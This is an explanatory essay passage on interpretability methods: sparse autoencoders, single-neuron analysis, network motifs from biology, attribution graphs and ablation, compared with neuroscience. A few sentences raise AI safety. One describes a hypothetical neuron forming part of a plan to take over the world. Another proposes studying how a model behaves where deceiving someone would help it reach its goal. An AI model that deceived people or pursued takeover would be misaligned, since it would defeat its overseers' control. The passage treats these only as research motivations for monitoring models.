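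Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Anthropic's researchers then scaled the method up to the company's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. *The Missing Curve Detectors* reports that sparse autoencoders applied to InceptionV1 found curve detectors that earlier researchers had missed among the single units, and split some polysemantic units into more interpretable parts.

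The method also has some theoretical support. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) argues that networks trained to classify things recover the underlying features up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding can then undo the transformation. The second claim uses results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. The argument depends on the features being sparse, and it may not fully apply to language models, which do more than classify.

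### Taking the method back to brain data

*A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* calls neuroscience the most natural field to benefit from these tools. It says they should transfer directly, and that the main bottleneck is the limits of brain recording. Two projects from 2025 provide some evidence of how far this is true.

In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to fMRI recordings from eight people who had each looked at about 10,000 photographs. They trained an autoencoder for each visual region to rebuild the voxel responses as sums of a few patterns. They took the photographs that activated each pattern most strongly, had one AI model caption them, and had another suggest what they had in common. This produced a list of about 1,300 concepts, such as bent knees, open mouths or hands holding objects. AI models then labelled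 every photograph for those concepts, so the researchers could score how consistently each pattern's top photographs showed a given concept.

They ran the same procedure on single voxels and on components from three older methods: principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and independent component analysis (ICA). They also repeated it with about 120,000 extra photographs that no participant had seen, using a model to predict the brain responses.

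| Method | Concepts matched, measured fMRI only | Concepts matched, with predicted fMRI added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |

The numbers are averages over the eight people, and a concept counts as matched if at least one pattern scores above 0.5. On measured data alone, the sparse autoencoder matches far more concepts than ICA. With the predicted responses added, ICA matches nearly as many, although the gap is wider at a stricter threshold of 0.8 (51 concepts for the sparse autoencoder and 34 for ICA). Much of the sparse autoencoder's advantage therefore seems to be that it needs less data, which helps a lot when each data point takes time in a scanner.

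The comparison also somewhat favors the sparse autoencoder, because a method that produces more patterns has more chances to match each concept, and sparse autoencoders produce a great many. The predicted responses rely on another AI model, whose own regularities could end up in the patterns, though Wasserman and colleagues guard against this by checking their interpretations on measured responses. They still report fine-grained patterns that nobody had described before, so this is a reasonable example of AI research giving neuroscientists something they lacked. However, these are patterns of blood flow across voxels, which may not correspond closely to the units the brain computes with.

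Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a model of neural recordings rather than to the recordings themselves. The model, POYO+, is a transformer trained on calcium imaging from the visual cortex of 256 mice, and it predicts things like what a mouse was looking at or how fast it was running. They put a TopK sparse autoencoder near the model's output, expanding 64 activations into 192 sparse ones, and tested it on striped patterns drifting in one of eight directions at one of five speeds.

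The original model identified the direction about 45 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance, and the version with the sparse autoencoder stayed above 40 percent. The sparse units were more selective, with the median one responding to 16 of the 40 combinations of direction and speed, compared with 36 for the median original unit. Some sparse units responded selectively to recordings from one genetic type of neuron, although nobody had trained the model to tell the types apart. Silencing the units associated with a variable made the model worse at processing that variable.

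This shows that the method works on a model of brain activity, which is not quite the same as finding units in a brain. Freeman and colleagues measured each unit's selectivity against the direction the model predicted, not the one the mouse saw, and the model was wrong more often than it was right. They tried to limit this problem by using trials with high-confidence predictions. Neuroscientists also already knew that the mouse visual cortex responds to the orientation and speed of stripes. That makes it a good place to test a tool, but it also means the study mostly recovered known facts.

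### Unstable dictionaries and disappointing results

Sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same network, which makes any one dictionary of features less convincing. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model activations shared only about 30 percent of their features when they differed just in their random starting weights. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failure modes, along with features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that split into narrower ones. One dictionary might have a feature for dogs where another has features for terriers and poodles. Both could reconstruct the activations well, and the training loss doesn't show which one the network uses.

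Some of the trouble may come from assuming that features are separate directions. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* collects cases where a network represents something as a curve or a loop. Days of the week and months of the year lie on circles, and historical years lie on a smooth curve. The network that does modular addition and the fly's compass work in a similar way. A sparse autoencoder can describe a circle only by cutting it into pieces, perhaps one for each day, and its description can easily leave out that the pieces form a circle. Many ways of cutting the circle are equally good, which would help explain why different runs produce different features.

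Sparse autoencoders also did poorly in practical tests. In March 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results on using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe on the model's raw activations worked very well, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Methodological disaster zone* notes a similar result on AxBench, a benchmark for finding and controlling concepts in language models, where sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

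Sparse autoencoders can still be useful despite these results because, unlike probes, they don't need labelled examples. A probe is probably the better choice for someone who already knows they want to detect harmful requests. Wasserman and colleagues had no list of concepts and wanted to find out which ones a brain region responds to. But detecting known dangers was one of the main reasons for building these dictionaries, and discovery is only useful if the features are real. The number of interpretable-looking features isn't good evidence that they are, because sparse autoencoders can produce such features even from networks with random weights.

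### The case for going back to single neurons

By 2026, some researchers had begun to ask whether the dictionaries were necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary units between its attention layers) are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder provides.

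In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had co-written some of the early work on polysemantic units, went much further. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the classic evidence for superposition was a series of mistakes. He now thinks that the cat-and-car unit detects V shapes, which appear in the contours of both cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the unit also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. In *I Can See Everything*, Thezvi quotes Cammarata admitting that he had seen the grid of images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing it might show.

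Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He made architectural changes of a kind that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that units in the small versions covered broader categories rather than arbitrary mixtures, such as one unit for all cars where a larger network had units for many kinds of car. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of room, the small versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

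For language models, Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative.) He warns that the numbers depend on where one sets the thresholds and on what counts as one thing.

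The most direct comparison with earlier work uses GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to analyse what GPT-2's neurons track. Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how the project used GPT-4 for this. It counted only 1.7 percent of the neurons, about 5,200, as interpretable. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now thinks about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the difference. A looser standard could explain some of it, because it is easier for a neuron to have one main meaning than to have an explanation that predicts its activations well. Thezvi makes a similar point about the larger jump from 1.7 to 90 percent, which also compares different models.

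Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports, and thought that Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Some of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. His more basic objection, according to the Hindustan Times, was that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee that they have the whole picture. For example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Likewise, in the three-arrow example, a correct description of each unit on its own would leave out what the pair represents.

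The worry about loose definitions is reasonable, because an inventive person can find a common theme in almost any set of pictures. The way to guard against this is to write the description first and then test what it predicts. Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), does some of this. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given only the description, another model could tell a passage that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. It could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Writing such text is a harder test than telling relevant text from random text, which is fairly easy. The paper also acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

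*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons do to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both when the prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These triggers look unrelated, but the neuron's effect is the same. A neuron adds the same pattern to the network, scaled up or down, every time it fires, so if it served two unrelated features, it should usually add a bit of both. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once only about 1 percent of the time or less, which is stronger evidence against superposition than a list of related triggers would be.

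Facts are still spread over many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap also found, and a large number of neurons matter at any moment. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92 percent of activations in the part of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

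That makes Nanda's objection more pressing. Among 286,000 neurons, there are about 41 billion pairs, and nobody can check them all for something like pointed objects and socks. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how models will behave in unexpected situations. A neuron's description comes from the text that researchers happened to run, and may be least reliable in those situations. So single neurons now look like a much better place to start than they did in 2023, at least in recent models, but understanding individual neurons isn't yet enough to understand a whole model.

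### Whether reading neuroscience first would have saved time

The 2020 article that made the cat-and-car unit famous came out seven years after Rigotti's paper on mixed selectivity and 24 years after sparse coding was introduced. AI researchers might have saved a lot of time by reading neuroscience first.

Some AI researchers had read the neuroscience work on sparse coding. Trenton Bricken, the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, later completed a Harvard thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), on sparsity as a feature common to brains and AI. Barez and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning. This is probably the best example so far of neuroscience giving AI researchers something they needed, since they had no good way to find features without labels. They could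 have had the method at most about three years earlier, and if Cammarata is right that it is a detour, they would have started on that detour earlier too.

Mixed selectivity would have helped AI researchers less than its resemblance to polysemanticity suggests. Rigotti and his colleagues explained why a population with plenty of cells might mix a few variables, but AI researchers wanted to know what to do when the variables were unknown and might outnumber the units. Looking at populations was sound advice, but it led to probes and decoders, which AI researchers were already using.

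Olshausen and Field's theory could even have supported reading neurons one at a time in a visual cortex that codes images sparsely, because in their account the dictionary patterns correspond to the neurons themselves. Researchers who built sparse autoencoders instead applied the same mathematics to the neurons' activations to look for underlying features. That was a reasonable response to the cat-and-car unit, but it relied on a correct interpretation of that unit.

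An older laboratory method might have helped more here. In the 1980s and 1990s, Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues studied cells in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area where many cells respond to complex objects. When they found an object that excited a cell, they removed colour, texture and detail from its picture step by step until they had the simplest image that still excited the cell. This was often a shape that nobody would have guessed from the object's name. If researchers had applied the same procedure to a picture of a car that excited the InceptionV1 unit, they might well have ended up with a V, and they could have done it in an afternoon in 2020.

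## Tracing connections with tools from systems biology and network science

Knowing what every unit in a network responds to doesn't explain how the units produce an answer together. Biologists had a similar problem around 2000, when they had long lists of genes and proteins but often couldn't say how a cell used them. In 2002, Yuri Lazebnik mocked this situation by imagining biologists trying to fix a radio. The same year, Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel published a method for finding structure in a wiring diagram by looking for small patterns that occur more often than expected by chance. AI researchers later adopted the idea and some of its vocabulary.

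### Counting loops in a bacterium

Cells use proteins called transcription factors to switch genes on or off, including the genes for other transcription factors. *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002) draws the known cases of this control in this bacterium as a graph. Each of its 424 nodes is an operon, a group of genes that the cell reads together. An arrow runs from one operon to another if the first produces a transcription factor that controls the second. The graph has 519 arrows, not counting those from an operon to itself.

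The pattern that stood out was the feed-forward loop, in which X controls Y and both control Z. It occurs 40 times. That number means little on its own, because a few transcription factors control a great many operons, and some loops would form around them by chance. To find out how many, the group shuffled the network. A simple way is to pick two arrows, A→B and C→D, replace them with A→D and C→B, and repeat until the network is well mixed. Every node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing arrows but has different partners.

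*Network Motifs* (Milo et al., 2002) reports 40 feed-forward loops in the real *E. coli* network, compared with an average of 7 in 1,000 shuffled networks, with a standard deviation of 3. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the real count and that average. These rounded figures give (40 − 7)/3 = 11, and the paper reports 10. A network motif is a pattern that is significantly more common in a real network than in shuffled versions of it. Milo et al. required that fewer than 1 percent of shuffled networks have at least as many copies as the real one. Of the 13 ways to connect three nodes, only the feed-forward loop met this threshold in *E. coli*.

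| Pattern | Real network | Shuffled networks | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward loops, *E. coli* | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Coherent loops only | 34 | 4.4 ± 3 | about 10 |
| Incoherent loops only | 6 | 2.5 ± 2 | about 1.8 |
| All feed-forward loops, worm neurons | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |

A loop is coherent if X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its indirect effect through Y, and incoherent if the two effects oppose each other. The last row comes from the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, where the arrows are synaptic connections.

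### What the loop does

A coherent loop can filter out brief signals. Suppose the cell makes Z only while X is active and Y is above half its maximum level. In Shen-Orr and colleagues' simple model, once X switches on, Y rises as 1 − e<sup>−t</sup> of its maximum, with time t measured in protein lifetimes. Y therefore takes 0.69 lifetimes to reach half its maximum. If the signal lasts only 0.5 lifetimes, Y reaches 0.39 of its maximum and the cell never makes Z. If the signal lasts 2 lifetimes, the cell starts making Z after 0.69 lifetimes and stops as soon as X switches off.

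A plain chain from X to Y to Z would also ignore brief signals. But after the longer signal ended, the cell would keep making Z for about another half a lifetime, until Y fell back below the threshold. The direct arrow from X to Z lets the cell stop making Z quickly while still ignoring brief signals.

*E. coli* has such a loop for digesting the sugar arabinose, and *Detection of persistent signals and its relation to coherent feed-forward loops* explains that the loop turns on the relevant genes when glucose is absent and arabinose is present. The filter presumably saves the cell from making enzymes whenever glucose briefly runs low. In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003) tested the loop in living bacteria by attaching a fluorescent protein to the system. The cells responded after a delay when the signal came on but without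 delay when it went off, as the model had predicted.

Researchers thus used the count to decide where to look, mathematics to propose a function, and an experiment to confirm it. But a pattern can be useful without being much more common than expected by chance. The incoherent loops in the table are only barely more common than that. *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System* (Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2006) reports 138 feed-forward loops in *E. coli*, counted using larger databases. About a third were of one incoherent type, and the researchers found that a loop of this type speeds up the response of the genes for digesting galactose. The genes got halfway to their final level in about a third of a cell generation, compared with more than a whole generation in a comparable system without the loop.

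A common pattern also doesn't necessarily have one function. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark made this point in 2006 about the bi-fan, another of Alon's motifs, in which two nodes both control the same two others. Its behaviour depends so much on the strengths of the connections that we can infer little about what it does from its shape alone.

### Choosing the right kind of random network

The worm result in the table has a more basic problem. *Comment on "Network Motifs"* (Artzy-Randrup et al., 2004) points out that neighbouring neurons are more likely to connect than distant ones, and that shuffling the arrows ignores distance. If B and C are both close to A, they are usually fairly close to each other, so connections between neighbours tend to form triangles.

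To show how much this could matter, they put 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with nearby pairs more likely to connect. The procedure didn't favour any pattern for its function, but the feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and a third motif from the worm were all significantly more common than in shuffled versions of the network. The worm's loops may still do something useful, but their excess isn't good evidence that evolution selected them. The objection is weaker for *E. coli*, because spatial clustering isn't a suitable assumption for gene regulation.

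The shuffled network is a null model, a version of the system that lacks the property being studied but is otherwise as similar as possible. A language model with random weights is another. If the null model also lacks some uninteresting property of the real system, researchers can easily mistake the effects of that property for a discovery.

### Motifs in a vision network

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues brought the idea into interpretability in *Zoom In* (2020), which introduced their Circuits work on InceptionV1. They noticed the same abstract patterns recurring, compared them to motifs in biology, and suggested that studying motifs might eventually matter more than studying individual circuits. Understanding how one motif works makes it easier to understand every circuit that contains it.

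One circuit motif is the union over cases. InceptionV1 has separate units for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The two pathways develop side by side over several layers, and each inhibits the other, which sharpens the difference between them. Both then excite a later unit that responds to a dog's head facing either way. A researcher who saw only that last unit's weights might wonder why it combined two different detectors, but seeing the whole circuit makes the reason fairly obvious. The same explanation could apply to any unit that combines cases the later layers can treat alike.

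Another motif is equivariance, where a family of units detects the same feature at different angles. The weights into one curve detector look like a rotated copy of the weights into the next, so understanding one detector explains much of how the others work. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that this part of the work retraces a long line of research on how cells in the monkey visual cortex respond to contours.

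These are motifs in a looser sense than Alon's. *Zoom In* doesn't test whether they occur more often than in shuffled networks, and they depend on what the units represent as well as on how they connect. A unit that combines left-facing and right-facing dog-head detectors is a union over cases, but the same wiring from two unrelated detectors would make a polysemantic unit. Cammarata now thinks the third motif, superposition, was mostly a misreading. A comparison with shuffled networks wouldn't have settled that dispute, since it is about what units represent, but it might have helped with claims about how common a pattern is. *Zoom In* mainly borrowed from biology the expectation that patterns would recur. This was useful, although people who study weights for long enough would probably have come to expect it anyway.

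### How an attribution graph is built

Tracing circuits by hand is much harder in a language model, where there are more units and where attention moves information between words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, does it with attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others while the model processed one prompt. The model in this case was Claude 3.5 Haiku. The construction goes roughly as follows:

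1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding a layer's activations, it predicts the output of the model's MLP blocks from a sparse set of features. A feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
2. They run the model on a prompt and substitute these features for the MLP blocks. They keep the attention patterns fixed at the values they had in the original run, and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the real one.
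3. With attention fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later feature is just its activation multiplied by a constant. If a "Texas" feature is active at 2 and the constant for its path to a "say Austin" feature is 0.4, the arrow between them has a strength of 0.8.
4. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the answer, and group similar features by hand.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or activate some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

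Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step.

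The graph also has a weaker arrow that runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so Dallas, Texas and Austin form a feed-forward loop with the same shape as the one for arabinose. This loop can't filter out brief signals the way the arabinose loop does, because the model processes each layer only once for a given word, and a signal within that pass has no duration. The loop is also unsurprising, because all the arrows in an attribution graph run forwards, so any three nodes that are all connected to each other form a feed-forward loop. In a graph without that restriction, two of the eight ways to direct a triangle's arrows would form a cycle instead. Someone who compared attribution graphs with shuffled networks that allowed cycles could therefore find an excess of feed-forward loops that came entirely from the order of the layers.

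### What the graphs leave out

The graph's biggest omission is attention. It takes as given which earlier words the model attended to, so it can't explain why the model attended to them, and for some prompts that is most of what we'd want to know. It also can't explain the computation that the features failed to capture, which it shows only as error terms. Inactive features don't appear at all, even when their suppression was important. The substitute model could also reach the right output in a different way from the original, which is why the last step matters so much.

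Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples in the paper are the successes. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so the Dallas graph doesn't show that the model usually finds capitals in two steps. A question about a more famous pair of cities might rely mostly on the direct arrow. Hu and colleagues worry that better tools for observing models have widened the gap between seeing a feature and understanding the computation, and have also made that gap harder to notice. For example, a neat graph can look like a complete mechanism.

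The paper's title and introduction draw heavily on biology, comparing the model to an organism shaped by evolution, its features to cells, and the new method to a microscope. Replacing this vocabulary with plain terms would not change any of the method's five steps. The researchers don't count motifs or use a biological null model, and anyone with access to the activations would try the experiments in the last step. The comparison does prepare readers to expect many particular mechanisms and few general laws, and it helps to justify a paper made up of case studies. That seems reasonable, but it concerns the style of research, and the method itself doesn't come from biology.

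### Importing measures from network neuroscience

*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a short paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that interpretability researchers should take measures directly from network neuroscience. That field treats the brain as a graph and studies properties of the whole graph.

Neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of connection. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, functional connectivity is correlation between the activity of two parts, and effective connectivity is the influence of one part on another. If one unit drives two others, the activity of those two will be correlated even if neither affects the other, so they have functional connectivity without effective connectivity. In a transformer, the weights give the structural connectivity and correlations between activations give the functional connectivity.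 To measure effective connectivity, researchers can use activation patching, in which they replace an activation in one run with its value from another and see what changes.

The paper sets conditions, which it calls a graph contract, that a researcher should meet before applying any of the measures. The researcher has to state what the nodes are (neurons, attention heads or features, for example), how effects between them become arrows, which prompts define the graph, what the null model is, and what behaviour the graph should predict. Four technical choices also need settling:

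- Many measures accept only positive numbers, so the researcher has to convert inhibition and excitation to strengths or put them in separate graphs.
- Nobody should quietly drop the direction of the arrows.
- Measures that need connections to be simply present or absent require a threshold, preferably one that gives every model in a comparison the same density.
- The null model should preserve the architecture, the density, each node's number of connections and the order of the layers.

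The last condition would prevent the mistake about feed-forward loops in attribution graphs.

The paper lists eight claims about transformers and what would count against each. One concerns the rich club, a tendency for the best-connected nodes to connect to each other. Suppose the ten best-connected attention heads in a model have 36 of the 45 possible connections among themselves. Heads with many connections would often connect to each other by chance, so this count is divided by the count from the null model. If the null model gives 34, the ratio is only 1.06. The claim is that the ratio is above 1 and that the members overlap with the heads that matter most for the model's behaviour. It fails if the ratio is 1 or less, or if the overlap is no greater than chance.

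Another claim is that graphs of a model's connections are modular, meaning they divide into groups with many connections inside them and few between them, and that these groups are meaningful. If so, the groups should match, better than chance, the functions that researchers have labelled separately, such as copying text or refusing requests. A more speculative claim is that a model moves through recurring states of connectivity as it processes a text. This claim fails if knowing the state doesn't help predict the model's behaviour on new text.

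The paper is a plan for a transfer and, as its abstract states, reports no transformer experiments, so it doesn't show whether the measures find anything that interpretability lacked. Its failure criteria make it better than most analogies between brains and AI, because someone could run the tests and find that the analogy is useless. The paper also acknowledges that the choice of threshold, prompts and null model can each change the result. With that much flexibility, which has already caused problems in neuroscience, researchers could easily find a rich club by trying enough combinations.

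The paper's best argument for mapping effective connections is practical. Further training can change a model's behaviour while leaving most of its weights nearly the same. Someone who compared only the weights before and after might miss the change, but a graph of effective connections could show that information now takes a different route.

### Connections that change with the input

The main objection to using these tools is that genes and brains have fixed wiring, while a transformer's effective connections change with every input. This is clearest in attention, where the model recomputes how much each word should draw on each earlier one. The effective connections to ordinary units change too. If a unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative, a small change in one input has no effect while the others keep the sum well below zero, even though that input's weight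 hasn't changed. *A Path Already Walked* concedes that a transformer gives rise to many possible graphs rather than one.

But the biological half of the objection is wrong, or at least too strong, because wiring alone doesn't determine influence in biological networks. In their 2006 experiment on galactose, Mangan and colleagues added a sugar called D-fucose, which detaches the loop's repressor from the gene. The fast response disappeared, although the wiring diagram had not changed. Luscombe and colleagues had reported in 2004 that yeast cells use quite different parts of their regulatory network under different conditions, and that few transcription factors are hubs in all of them. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, can likewise make one small circuit in a crab produce several different rhythms. Neuroscientists use a separate notion of effective connectivity largely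 because influence can change while the wiring stays the same.

Part of the remaining objection is about speed, because a transformer can change its effective connections from one word to the next, while gene regulation takes minutes. The difference in density seems more important to me because it affects what there is to count.

The bacterium's 519 arrows are only 0.3 percent of the roughly 179,000 possible between 424 nodes, so the presence of an arrow is informative. In a transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero and nearly every unit can affect nearly every later one. This fixed graph is so dense that counting patterns in it would show almost nothing until somebody chose a threshold for which connections to count.

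Researchers can get around this by building a graph for each of many prompts and testing which patterns recur more often than in a suitable null model. This takes much more work than shuffling one network, and it supports claims only about what the model does on those prompts, not about what it contains. Researchers can still look for motifs or use brain-network measures in transformers, but they can't treat a single attribution graph as the model's wiring diagram.

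### Reducing a model to what a behaviour needs

A researcher can try to find out how few of the connections matter instead of describing them all. One neuroscientist, who trained at the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, proposes doing this with model reduction, a method from research on rats. It replaces a model with thousands of parameters with one that keeps only what is needed to predict a particular behaviour.

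The starting point was a very detailed simulation of neurons in a rat's cortex, with thousands of synapses at known positions. The neuroscientist and a colleague chose one narrow condition, a touch to a single whisker of an anaesthetised rat. They grouped the synapses by whether they were excitatory or inhibitory, how far they were from the cell body and how recently they had been active, and then searched for the weights that best predicted the neuron's spikes. The result was short enough to write in one line:

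P(spike) = f(weighted sum of active synapses − penalty for a recent spike)

The weights depend only on a synapse's type, distance and timing, and f is a simple curve that turns the total into a probability. This formula predicted the simulated neuron's spikes with 97 percent accuracy. Seven simulated neurons with different shapes and ion channels all did qualitatively the same computation.

For AI, researchers could pick a condition that matters for safety, such as situations where deceiving someone would help a model reach its goal, and look for the simplest description of how the model gets from input to behaviour in that condition. Nobody had tried this on a language model when this was proposed, and some behaviours may have no simple description. Even in rats, the reduced model needs extra features when the animal moves its own whiskers.

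That last point is a serious problem for the safety application, because a reduced model, like a neuron's description, may fail in situations that nobody thought to include. AI researchers also already have a similar method, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. It automatically removes a model's connections one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output too much. On a task about comparing years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in a small version of GPT-2, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The neuroscientist's method groups inputs and fits a new model instead of deleting parts of the old one. It might find a simple rule where thousands of connections each matter a little, but that is still a guess.

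### Sparse features in protein and genome models

Biologists have also started to use interpretability tools, mostly on AI models trained on biological sequences. A protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids in a protein, much as an ordinary language model predicts words. In the process, it could learn things about proteins that biologists don't know.

In InterPLM, Elana Simon and James Zou (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, Meta's protein model. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the places where a protein binds other molecules. These features covered up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 single neurons per layer matched known concepts, and they covered only 15. Some of this large gap must come from the autoencoder having far more units than the layer has neurons, as with the fMRI comparison.

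The disagreements between features and the database were more interesting. One feature responded to a short sequence called a Nudix box, which occurs in a family of enzymes. It also responded strongly to a protein whose database entry didn't mention one. A different database did list a Nudix box for that protein, so the feature was correct and the first database was missing a label.

Researchers at the Arc Institute and Goodfire did something similar in 2025 with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all kinds of organisms. They found features that corresponded to boundaries between the coding and noncoding parts of genes, binding sites for transcription factors, and structural elements of the encoded proteins. Another feature responded both to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and to CRISPR spacers, the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. This suggests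 that the feature tracks viral origin and not just one type of sequence.

In all of these cases, the confirmation came from existing biological records, not new laboratory experiments. Even the missing Nudix label, a useful correction, was already in another database. Biology is still an unusually good place to test sparse features, because experiments on cells provide a check that doesn't depend on the model. If a feature picks out a stretch of protein that matches nothing in any database, biologists can alter that stretch and see whether the protein stops working. Features in a language model often have no equivalent check, because their interpretations can be compared only with the model itself.

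## Testing explanations by damaging or changing the system

Researchers intervene in brains and AI models because recording activity doesn't show which activity matters. They change part of the system and observe the effect, as a biologist might alter a stretch of protein to see whether it stops working. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made this point to Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. He said that many questions about how a network works are about what information it contains and what information it uses.

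### Information that a system holds but doesn't use

A probe can detect information that plays no significant part in a computation, as with the sixth frequency in the modular-addition network. Hu and colleagues cite cases from both brains and language models. In 2018, Tijl Grootswagers and his team trained decoders to identify the category of an object from fMRI recordings of people looking at pictures. If people rely on a region's activity to categorise objects, they should be quicker to categorise the objects that are easier to decode from that region. The decoders worked across much of the visual system, but their results predicted people's speed in only some of the regions. The test narrows the list of regions that people might use to categorise objects, but it doesn't prove that they use the remaining ones, since a region's activity could correlate with quick responses without causing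 them.

In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and her co-authors trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They arranged the training data so that certain grammatical properties, such as tense, couldn't help with the task. Probes could still read those properties from the models' activations. Much of the information came from the word representations the models started with, so it was present before they learned the task, and learning the task didn't require removing it.

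Another study that Hu and colleagues cite found that how accurately a probe reads a property is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on that property. To measure that dependence, researchers have to change something inside the model and see how its behaviour changes, however accurate the probe is.

### Lesions and ablation, stimulation and steering

The simplest change is to remove a part. Neuroscientists do this with lesions, or temporarily with drugs, cooling or light. AI researchers ablate a unit by fixing its activation at some value, often zero. But zero can be an unusual value for that unit. If a unit's activation is between 4.9 and 5.1 for every input, it carries very little information, but later layers may depend on getting roughly 5. Setting the unit to zero could then ruin the output and make the unit look important. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery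 for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) discusses how this kind of criticism led researchers to substitute the unit's average activation, or its activation on another input.

An additional problem with brain lesions is that they may not match the boundaries of the area being studied. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* explains that an intervention large enough to silence a whole area may also silence its neighbours, while a smaller one may spare enough of the area to support the behaviour.

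*Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* describes experiments that damaged Uva, a small part of the songbird's thalamus, and the tissue around it. Damage to both severely disrupted the songs of eight birds. Damage to the surrounding tissue alone did the same in two birds, while damage confined to Uva caused no significant disruption in three. A researcher who had run only the first experiment would probably have concluded that the damage to Uva caused the disruption. Three birds are too few to show that Uva has no effect, but they are enough to make that conclusion doubtful. Ablation in an artificial network avoids this problem because researchers can choose exactly which units to change.

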